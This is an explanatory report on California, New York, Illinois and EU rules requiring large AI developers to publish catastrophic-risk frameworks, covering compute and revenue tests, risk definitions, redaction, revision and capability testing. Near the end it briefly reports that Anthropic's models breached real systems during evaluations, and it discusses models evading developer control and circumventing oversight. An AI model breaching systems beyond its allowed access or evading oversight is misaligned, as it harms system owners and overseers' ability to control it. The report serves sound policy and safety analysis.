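# Catastrophic-risk frameworks required of large AI developers: what they must contain and how regulators could check them

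## Which developers the laws cover and what counts as catastrophic risk

A frontier AI framework is a document in which the developer of a highly capable AI model sets out how it will assess and limit the risk that the model contributes to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack. Developers began publishing them voluntarily in 2023. California has required them from the largest developers since 1 January 2026. New York's requirement starts on 1 January 2027 and Illinois's on 1 January 2028, and the European Union's AI Act imposes a similar duty. The three states also require developers to follow their own frameworks, so each company in effect writes some of its own legal obligations.

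A few technical terms recur in all of these laws. A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, for instance whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a computer network without help. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as refusals, monitoring, access limits or security around the weights; the statutes use the word "mitigation".

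### From company policies to statutes

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Both called for stronger safeguards as models reached higher levels of dangerous capability. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish similar frameworks. These commitments were not legally binding, and a company could rewrite its policy at any time.

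Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt at a statute, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in September 2024. According to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*, he objected mainly that the bill covered all large models regardless of risk, when it should have covered risky models of any size. Newsom then convened a group of academics, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published on 17 June 2025, the group agreed with him that size should not be the only test.

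Wiener's next bill was meant to carry out the report's recommendations, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) called it much narrower than its predecessor. Newsom signed the bill, referred to here as the California Act, on 29 September 2025. The opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) explain why a voluntary practice became a legal duty: publishing frameworks had become an industry best practice, but not every developer reported consistently or fully enough. The bill sets no start date, so it took effect on the state's default date, 1 January 2026.

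Newsom's objection to SB 1047 largely applies to the California Act too. The Act still selects models by training compute, and the revenue test it adds measures a company's resources, not its model's danger. The California Legislature partly conceded this in its findings, where it wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

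New York and Illinois followed California's wording closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the New York Act in December 2025 and, according to the law firm Davis Polk, signed the final version on 27 March 2026. That version is bill S8828, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois legislature adopted SB 315 on 29 May 2026 and the governor signed it on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of the same trend.

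| Law | Who it covers | From what date | Authority responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties fall on those whose group had over $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General enforces |
| New York Act | Same two tests, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state and the Empire AI consortium | 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General enforces |
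| Illinois Act | Same two tests | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General enforces |
| EU AI Act, with the EU Code as one way to comply | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations; no revenue test | 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | AI Office of the European Commission |

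Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that in Illinois the requirement for a disclosure statement and the whistleblower duties start in 2027, and the framework and audit requirements in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the 2028 date only to the framework and the audit, so on its face the duties to publish transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents also start in 2027. However, a large developer can hardly summarise assessments "pursuant to" a framework that Illinois does not yet require. In the EU, providers who had a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply.

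Congress could still override the state laws. The California Act does not apply where federal law preempts it, but as of late November 2026 no federal statute did. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main attempts so far as an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. As introduced in July 2026, it would have barred states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's two sponsors has since proposed letting more protective state laws stand but has not released the full text.

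### The two coverage tests

All three state laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had already used 10^26 operations as a reporting threshold before any of these laws existed. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares five earlier definitions, two of them from that order.

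That addition can decide the outcome. Suppose a developer pretrains a model, which means training it for the first time on a very large body of text and other data, with 8 × 10^25 operations. The developer then puts the model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well, and this takes 3 × 10^25 more:

8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 11 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

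After pretraining, the model is a fifth below the threshold of 10^26 operations. It crosses the threshold two thirds of the way through reinforcement learning, once that stage has used more than 2 × 10^25 operations. If the developer had stopped at 1.9 × 10^25, the total would have been 9.9 × 10^25 and the model would have stayed below the threshold. A modest round of fine-tuning six months later could then have pushed it over. A developer near the threshold therefore needs to keep a running total for each model for as long as it continues to train that model.

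A developer can be covered before its model meets the compute threshold. The California and New York Acts define a frontier developer as anyone who has begun to train a frontier model and "intends to use" enough compute to reach the threshold. If the developer in the example planned the reinforcement learning from the outset, it was a frontier developer on the first day of pretraining. The Illinois definition doesn't mention intention and covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model. This probably has the same effect, but it gives a developer whose plans changed midway more room to dispute its status.

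On the natural reading, the Acts count compute per model, so a developer could take one base model of 8 × 10^25 operations and train two versions with 1.5 × 10^25 more each, and neither would reach 10^26. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is a bigger gap, because the small model may be nearly as capable while its own training takes far fewer operations. None of the three Acts has a rule for distillation.

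A company might take another company's open model, trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, and train it further with 2 × 10^24 of its own. The total is 1.01 × 10^26, so the result appears to be a frontier model. In California and New York, whether the second company is a frontier developer depends on whether the compute "the person has used" includes the first company's compute, which neither Act specifies.

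How much a developer has to do depends on its revenue. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, including revenue unrelated to AI. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it.

If the developer in the example took in $420 million in 2026 and a parent company that controls it took in $200 million, the group total is $620 million and the developer is large for all of 2027. The revenue of a minority investor without control would not count. Without the parent, the developer would be an ordinary frontier developer throughout 2027, even if its own revenue passed $500 million that February. In that case it would become large on 1 January 2028, and neither the California Act nor the New York Act gives it a transition period to write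 its framework.

An ordinary frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model, with items such as the release date and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a framework on ten required subjects, add summaries of its risk assessments to the transparency report, and send the state confidential summaries of the risk from its internal use of its models. New York and Illinois add a disclosure statement on ownership and contacts, and Illinois adds a yearly independent audit. The main penalty clauses in all three Acts apply only to large frontier developers, which widens the difference between the two groups.

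Neither test depends on whether the developer has released a model. These laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, which includes publishing the weights. Deployment triggers the transparency report, but the framework is required even without deployment, so a large developer that keeps its best model in-house still needs a framework that covers that model.

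Geographic limits exclude very few models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the New York Act covers only models with some link to the state, while the California Act has no express territorial limit and may apply to developers elsewhere. A model that anyone can use over the internet will almost always operate "in part" in New York. Under the EU AI Act, the model in the example crossed the 10^25 threshold one-eighth of the way through pretraining, and its developer's revenue is irrelevant. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU presumption but not under any of the state laws.

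By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The California Legislature told it to favour tests that are simple, that a developer can apply before training starts, and that outsiders can verify. Training compute meets the first two criteria reasonably well, but outsiders can't easily verify it because the developer holds the records that would prove the total. A regulator who doubted a developer's claim to have used 9.9 × 10^25 operations would need the training logs.

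### What makes a risk catastrophic

Everything in a framework depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which is the same in substance in all three states. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that certain conduct by a frontier model will cause harm above a certain size in a single incident. The developer must also contribute materially to that harm by building, storing, using or releasing the model.

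The harm is large enough to count as catastrophic if more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or if property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. On the ordinary reading, deaths and serious injuries are added together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough, but exactly 50 casualties would not. Property can be tangible or intangible. The California and New York Acts exclude falls in share value, as does the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. If a model destroys $200 million of equipment and the owner's market value drops by $5 billion, only the $200 million counts.

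The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of the following:

- giving someone expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- engaging in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

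The weapons clause covers help to a human wrongdoer, but the clause on cyberattacks and crimes does not, or at least not obviously. If a criminal group used a model to write and steer an attack on a hospital network, while its own people chose the targets and approved each step, the case would fall outside the clause on a plain reading because humans supervised the model throughout. One could argue that "meaningful" oversight must mean oversight by somebody who is trying to prevent harm, but the Acts do not define the word. Company frameworks commonly treat expert help to human hackers as a central danger, so a developer that copied only the statutory definition would have a narrower framework than the industry norm.

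There are also three exclusions. One covers information in a model's output that the public can already get, in "a substantially similar form", from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer cannot excuse its model by showing that a competitor's model gives the same answer. The exclusion is harder to apply when a model combines steps scattered over forty published papers into one working protocol, because every fact was public but arguably nothing "substantially similar" to the protocol was. The exclusion is also limited to information, so it probably does not cover a model that troubleshoots a failed experiment over several weeks.

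The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. This exclusion covers lawful federal military use but not use by a state or a foreign government. The remaining exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It adds little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution.

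Much serious harm falls outside the definition, mostly because the harm must come from a "single incident". If a model running unsupervised commits 1,000 separate frauds of $2 million each, the losses total $2 billion, but no single incident comes near the threshold. Bad medical advice that leads to 60 separate deaths over a year is excluded for the same reason, and would also fail the conduct test. The Acts do not define an incident. A self-spreading program that damages 10,000 companies in a weekend might be one incident or 10,000, so a framework that covers cyberattacks should state which reading the developer uses. Election manipulation, discrimination and job losses are not covered at any scale.

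The Acts also set no probability at which a risk becomes "foreseeable and material." Two developers could disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack is material without either contradicting the text.

California's whistleblower chapter defines catastrophic risk more broadly, using "foundation model" instead of "frontier model". It can therefore protect an employee responsible for managing these risks who reports a danger from one of the company's smaller models, which the company's framework need not cover.

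The EU definition is broader. Systemic risk under the AI Act includes large-scale effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of casualties and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. The EU Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A developer that wants to use one document in both the EU and the US will have to cover the EU list.

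### Whether New York's definitions match California's

Law firms have given clients conflicting accounts of the New York Act. Loring (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, put the harm threshold at 100 or more deaths or serious injuries and described frontier models as those with compute costs above $100 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) also gave a $100 million threshold for compute spending. Morrison Foerster, by contrast, reported that the Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same thresholds as California's law.

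The New York State Senate's text of S8828 confirms Morrison Foerster's account. Its second section repeals and replaces the entire article that the 2025 bill created. The new article drops the term "critical harm" and defines catastrophic risk by harm to "more than fifty people" or more than $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of cost, and a large frontier developer is one with more than $500 million in revenue.

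The 100-person figure comes from that earlier bill, as the summary in the National Law Review confirms. The bill also included a rule that covered distilled models. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), written after Hochul signed the final version, describes the same replacement of terms and thresholds. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, reports that the March 2026 amendments removed the $100 million floor and the distillation rule.

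The sources disagree because of when they were written. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in December 2025 and Loring on 2 January 2026, both before S8828 was in print. Loring knew that amendments were coming and included the revenue test, the lower penalties and the new oversight office, but his definitions of critical harm and frontier model came from the statute as first signed. A compliance team using his alert would set its casualty threshold at about twice the legal one and would leave out models that evade human control, which the earlier definition of critical harm did not list.

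## Writing, redacting and revising the framework

Under section 22757.12(a) of the California Act, a developer must describe in its framework how it "approaches" each of ten subjects. One vague sentence per subject might satisfy that wording, but it would not help a reader check a year later whether the company did what it wrote.

Most of the examples below come from two documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's legal framework under the California Act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a voluntary policy with some unusually specific commitments, and Anthropic has since replaced it.

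### The ten required subjects

1. Standards and best practices. OpenAI writes that emerging standards such as ISO 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework inform its approach, and nobody could ever show that to be false. Its security chapter is more useful on the same subject. There it claims ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits, and an outside assessor either issued those documents or didn't.

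2. Capability thresholds. The developer has to describe how it defines and tests the levels of ability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. "We monitor for dangerous capabilities" only mentions the subject. OpenAI's second tier for biological and chemical threats is specific enough to argue about: a model reaches it by giving people with a basic technical background meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021. The next section deals with how to set such levels.

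3. Safeguards that follow from the test results. OpenAI writes that it tailors safeguards to a model's capability, but its framework does not match particular safeguards to particular tiers. Anthropic's version 2.2 did. If a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use such weapons, Anthropic had to apply a package of protections called ASL-3, so a reader who knew the test result knew what to look for.

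4. Review before release or extensive internal use. A company could write that its leadership "considers safety" before every launch. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided on the basis of a written report, and they had to share the decision and the report with the board before going ahead. Each of those steps leaves a record.

5. Third-party assessment. OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which it cannot fail to do. By contrast, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) the company undertook to obtain at least one outside review whenever a risk report covers its most capable class of model and has significant redactions.

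6. Updates. This entry must cover what triggers a change to the framework, and also how the developer decides that it has modified a model enough to need a new transparency report. "As appropriate" answers neither question. In version 2.2 Anthropic used a numerical trigger for full retesting, which a drafter could adapt: a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines training compute with better algorithms, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

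7. Security of unreleased model weights. The statute mentions both internal and external parties, so a framework that deals only with outside hackers is incomplete. OpenAI lists encryption, approval by more than one person, and detailed logging. Anthropic also named attackers that its ASL-3 security did not aim to stop, including sophisticated insiders and state programmes that specifically target the company. Such an admission tells a reader more than another page of controls would.

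8. Critical safety incidents. OpenAI describes the stages from detection to external reporting but leaves the severity criteria in an internal response plan. A reader could do more with an entry that named the person who decides whether an event is reportable and gave that person a deadline in hours.

9. Internal governance. OpenAI refers to "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" without giving their frequency. In version 3.0 Anthropic promised the board quarterly updates on reports of noncompliance, and an auditor can count those.

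10. Risk from internal use. OpenAI applies its process to internally deployed models "in some cases", with respect to the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The Act gives circumvention as one example of internal risk, so OpenAI's entry looks narrower than the subject. It doesn't obviously cover an employee who misuses an unreleased model. A later section covers the internal-use duties.

Definitions need the same care. OpenAI's definition of the risks it covers includes a model contributing to "greater than 50 fatalities", while the Act also counts serious injuries. An attack with 10 deaths and 200 serious injuries would meet the Act's threshold but not OpenAI's. OpenAI closes the gap elsewhere in the document by stating that its term "systemic risks" includes catastrophic risks under the Act. A drafter could avoid the problem by copying the statutory definition.

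### What the EU Code adds

OpenAI can use one document for both California and the EU because most of the ten subjects have a counterpart in the EU Code: capability tiers, safeguards, release decisions, outside experts, security, incidents, internal responsibilities and updates. Standards and internal use match less closely. On standards, OpenAI's nearest commitment is to keep its framework "state-of-the-art". California treats internal use as a separate subject, while the Code covers it mainly by requiring safeguards throughout a model's lifecycle.

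The regimes differ more in what they demand under each heading. California requires a developer to describe its approach to applying safeguards. Measure 5.1 of the Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), requires signatories to implement safeguards that keep the risk from a model acceptable, so they have to decide what counts as acceptable. California requires a review before release, but the Act sets no criterion that a model must meet to pass.

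OpenAI's account shows how a developer can decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. Before release, OpenAI runs evaluations with preset performance levels that would indicate a new risk tier. It then considers other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model, and makes what it calls a holistic judgement about whether the model has reached that tier. It weighs the remaining risk against its safeguards and allows a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold.

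That is much more than California requires. But OpenAI publishes no figure or test for "acceptable", so readers learn the procedure but not how much risk the company will tolerate.

OpenAI's framework includes other duties that apply only in the EU. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the report on its most capable models. It may skip the update if their capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. If OpenAI finds that it has not followed the Code, it must draft and carry out a remediation plan. It must also address harmful manipulation, which California leaves out. OpenAI has set no tiers for that risk and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

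California is stricter about publication. It requires a developer to publish the framework itself, subject to redactions. OpenAI describes the framework it publishes in California as a public summary of its Safety and Security Framework for the EU. If the EU text is more detailed, as the word "summary" suggests, then OpenAI is bound in California by the less detailed text.

Drafters can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based it mainly on the EU Code and released it into the public domain, but warns that it may not fully satisfy the Code.

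### Precision and legal exposure

None of the three state laws sets a minimum level of safety that a framework must meet, so each law binds developers only to what they chose to write.

Suppose one developer writes that before every release it will run a virology test and a two-week trial with outside biologists, and another writes that it will "conduct evaluations as appropriate". Both skip the trial before a rushed launch. The first developer has broken the law, but the second, which promised the public nothing specific, probably hasn't. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That is small for a company with over $500 million in revenue, but a finding that the company broke its own safety rules would also hurt its reputation.

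A developer can easily fall short of a precise commitment. In notes on its policy's revisions, Anthropic (2026) lists lapses from the policy's first year. It finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish a safety buffer that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the evaluation interval to six months. The policy was voluntary, but if the deadline had been in a framework under the California Act, missing it could have been a violation, which a company could avoid by setting no deadline.

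In November 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that the Act would let a large company declare, in effect, that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". It also pointed out that a company could discard any commitment by publishing a new version of its framework, and would have no statutory duty to reduce a catastrophic risk it discovered in a model already in use. The group preferred the original version of New York's law, which required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable risks. New York has since replaced that version with one close to California's.

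Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) reaches a similar verdict. It scores the Act against ten governance principles and finds only partial or vague alignment. It concludes that the Act provides "disclosure of intent" where the principles call for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. That result depends on the choice of principles, since a disclosure law will always score badly against principles that call for verified performance.

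The objection is slightly overstated as a reading of the law. The Act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks." A company that published a page saying it had no protocols would arguably not have written a framework, and so would be in breach. But the definition does not rule out weak protocols. A developer could promise one short test per model and a meeting to discuss the score, and it would be hard to name a subject on the list that it had not addressed.

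Defenders of the Act reply that nobody yet knows enough to write the right protocols into law. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer and colleagues (2026) warn that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while late ones may leave society exposed. On this view, the Act should let companies design their own practices, since they hold much of the expertise, and have public bodies check their claims. The report leaves some choices, including how detailed frameworks should be, to California's early implementation. One contributor now works at Anthropic and another at California's Office of Emergency Services, so the report reflects both inside knowledge and some interest in the outcome.

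Anthropic's experience supports this reply. In explaining its 2026 policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. The same tests don't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial finished. A statute that had prescribed the 2023 tests would now require companies to run tests that provide very little information about the risk.

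Yet this is mainly an argument for leaving methods open. It does not justify omitting a duty to act when a developer's own assessment shows an unacceptable risk. The EU Code imposes such a duty without prescribing methods. Politics probably explains more of the difference. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. Anthropic praised the California Act's flexibility before it took effect, but its June 2026 proposal for federal law included the testing of covered models for catastrophic risk and the licensing of evaluators among the functions that Congress might take on.

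A commitment can be precise and still workable if it includes its own exception. For example, a framework could say, "We will complete the expert trial before release. If we cannot, the safety committee will approve a named substitute and record why." This wording gives the company a lawful way to handle a late trial and gives an outsider two records to request.

### Compliance documents beside voluntary policies

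On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with the Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said the plan, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; and loss of control. Its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a separate, voluntary statement of what the company considers best practice.

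OpenAI made a similar split when it published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called its older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the new document applies the relevant parts of that framework. OpenAI said it keeps both because the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary, may go beyond current law, define catastrophic risk differently and apply regardless of legal compute thresholds.

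For Google, Meta and xAI, the Future of Life Institute's comparison uses Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (22 September 2025), Meta's Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (14 July 2025) and xAI's Risk Management Framework (20 August 2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) also includes these three companies among its twelve. All three policies predate the signing of the California Act on 29 September 2025. They may cover many of the Act's ten subjects, but they could not have been written in response to the enacted law. Anyone assessing these companies today should look for a later version or a separate compliance document that names the Act, and check it against the ten subjects.

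When a company has two documents, the duty to comply attaches most clearly to the one it designates. OpenAI removes any doubt by writing that, under the California Act, "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework". A commitment that appears only in the voluntary policy is then probably not enforceable as a framework commitment. There are three ways in which the voluntary policy might still matter legally:

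- The compliance framework may refer to it. OpenAI sends readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it governs release decisions. A regulator could argue that the appendix has become part of the binding text, and OpenAI could answer that it only offered background.
- The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. If a voluntary policy describes monitoring that does not exist, the company may be liable unless it wrote in good faith and reasonably. An abandoned promise is different, because it was not false if the company meant it at the time.
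- The statutory definition of a framework depends on content, not title, so a voluntary policy full of risk protocols could arguably meet it. Anthropic has made that argument harder. In a footnote to version 3.0 it states that it uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense, for dangers such as existential threats, and deals with the California definition in separate documents.

A reader who wants to know what a company must do should start with the compliance document, even if the voluntary policy is longer and better known.

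### What a developer may redact

The Act lets a developer redact its published framework and transparency reports when "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. In the published version, the developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

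Blacking out text without explanation would not meet this rule. A developer would probably meet it by adding a note such as "We have removed the names of two laboratory protocols used in our biology tests, because they would help an attacker." This note identifies the kind of information removed and the reason, without revealing the names. The Act does not require anyone to approve redactions in advance. It also doesn't specify when the five years begin, so a cautious developer would count from publication and keep the unredacted text of every version separately.

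Companies cannot assume that their voluntary redaction practices comply with California's law. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework lists grounds for redacting its risk reports that "include but are not limited to" legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. It counts contractual obligations as legal compliance and confidential business information as intellectual property. California allows redactions only on the grounds listed in its law. Privacy would justify a redaction only if a statute required it or another listed ground applied. The listed grounds include compliance with federal or state law, which does not cover a contract with a supplier, and protection of trade secrets, which does not cover all confidential business information.

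Anthropic has a useful test that the Act lacks. It treats a report as "significantly redacted" if someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. By that standard, a developer could harmlessly hide the address of a data centre, but not the score at which a model counts as dangerous.

A weakness of the redaction rule is that it applies only to information the developer wrote down, so here too the Act is harder on companies that are precise. A company that writes "we will complete 300 hours of expert testing" and blacks out the number must justify the deletion and keep the original, while one that writes "we will complete sufficient expert testing" has redacted nothing and owes no explanation.

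### Revision and the pledge that Anthropic dropped

A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The Act does not define "material", set a standard for the justification or forbid a developer to weaken its commitments.

The 30 days run from the date of the change, so the public may not learn of it until after it takes effect. For example, a developer could relax a testing rule on 1 March, release a model under the relaxed rule on 10 March, and publish the new text and the reasons for the change on 31 March. Whether it complied on 10 March is debatable, because the framework on its website still contained the old rule. Publishing changes before they take effect avoids this problem, and Anthropic's voluntary policy requires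 publication on or before the effective date. OpenAI has promised only to publish material changes within 30 days of an update, though it also adds a changelog and presents such changes to a board committee.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite shows how much a revision can change. In the earlier version 2.2, the company described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If a model in training matched or exceeded one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic promised to "pause training" until that security was in place. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones.

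Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, made competitors' behaviour central. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it states that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It promises to delay development or deployment in only two situations. In the first, it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

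In that version, Anthropic defined a "highly capable" model as one that could speed up AI research roughly enough to fit two years of past progress into one. The ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon would therefore not by itself trigger a promised delay. Anthropic did commit to maintaining or improving its existing ASL-3 protections for models with that ability.

The company gave its reasons publicly, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also cited ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and future safeguards that no company could build alone, such as security against the most capable state attackers. It rejected the option of keeping the old structure and defining the higher safety levels so loosely that compliance was easy, which it considered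 contrary to the policy's purpose. The company also added obligations, including a public risk report every three to six months.

This is a serious defence, and an honest revision is better than a pledge that the company has made meaningless without saying so. But a promise to pause is valuable mainly when competition gives the company a strong reason not to pause, and under version 3.0 the promise mostly lapses in that case.

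The Act would have done little to stop it. Anthropic had designated a different document as its legal framework, so the revision rule did not apply unless that document also contained the pledge. Even if the rule had applied, Anthropic would have complied, because it published the new text and an explanation on the day the change took effect, well within the 30 days allowed. In December 2025 the company had written that the Act ensures such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". That is accurate, but the word "quietly" is important, because a developer may abandon almost any commitment if it announces the change and gives reasons.

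Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too. An outsider can check whether a company paused when it had promised to, but could almost never show that it had failed to consider pausing strongly enough. Anthropic also changed the definition of a "highly capable" model in April and again in July. That definition determines when the promised delays and compulsory outside reviews apply, so Anthropic changed the scope of both commitments while leaving their wording almost intact. Anyone comparing two versions of a framework therefore needs to read the definitions as closely as the commitments.

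## Setting capability thresholds and testing models against them

The California Act lets developers set their own capability thresholds and tests, so whoever drafts a framework has to devise a test that a team can run before a release, based on a catastrophe that has never happened.

### From a route to catastrophe to a test

Setting a capability threshold starts with describing a route to catastrophe in enough detail that someone could disagree with it. Suppose a user gives a model a one-line goal and leaves it running. The model breaks into a software supplier's network and uses it to wipe the machines of the supplier's customers, costing them more than $1 billion. That would probably meet the Act's definition, because no human meaningfully supervised the attack. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions that a risk must meet before the company tracks it closely. There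 must be a plausible path to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability behind it. The harm must also be severe, newly possible compared with older tools, and either immediate or beyond remedy.

The developer then works out what the model itself has to contribute. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its main thresholds as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm by one of the foreseeable paths. In the example, the model has to be able to chain dozens of steps across several machines without help, but it doesn't have to provide the server, because anyone can rent one. A developer who tests only single skills, such as finding a flaw in one program, is testing for a weaker capability.

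A capability threshold sets a level of ability, measured against a baseline. OpenAI's baseline for biological and chemical weapons is the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for novel weapons. Keeping these baselines fixed matters because if a developer compared each model only with its predecessor, every model in a long series could add a little help without any of them crossing the threshold.

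Nobody can test a model by letting it carry out a real attack, so developers use substitute tests. OpenAI checks its automated tests, which have preset scores, against slower studies such as laboratory trials. Google DeepMind adds "alert thresholds", which should give a warning before a model can reach the main threshold between two assessments. It is hard to say how much earlier the warning should come. Anthropic used a sixfold safety buffer but dropped it in October 2024 because it thought the science was too immature to predict the right size.

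Testers also have to draw out everything the model can do, which researchers call elicitation. A model that refuses a question scores zero on it whether or not it knows the answer. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task). If the company plans to release the weights, its testers should also fine-tune the model, as an attacker could. OpenAI still treats any single result as a "lower bound", since people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

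This kind of testing is hazardous because it gives tools to a model whose refusals are switched off. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* mentions Anthropic's finding that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. A testing plan therefore needs to cover how the test network is isolated as well as how the tests are scored.

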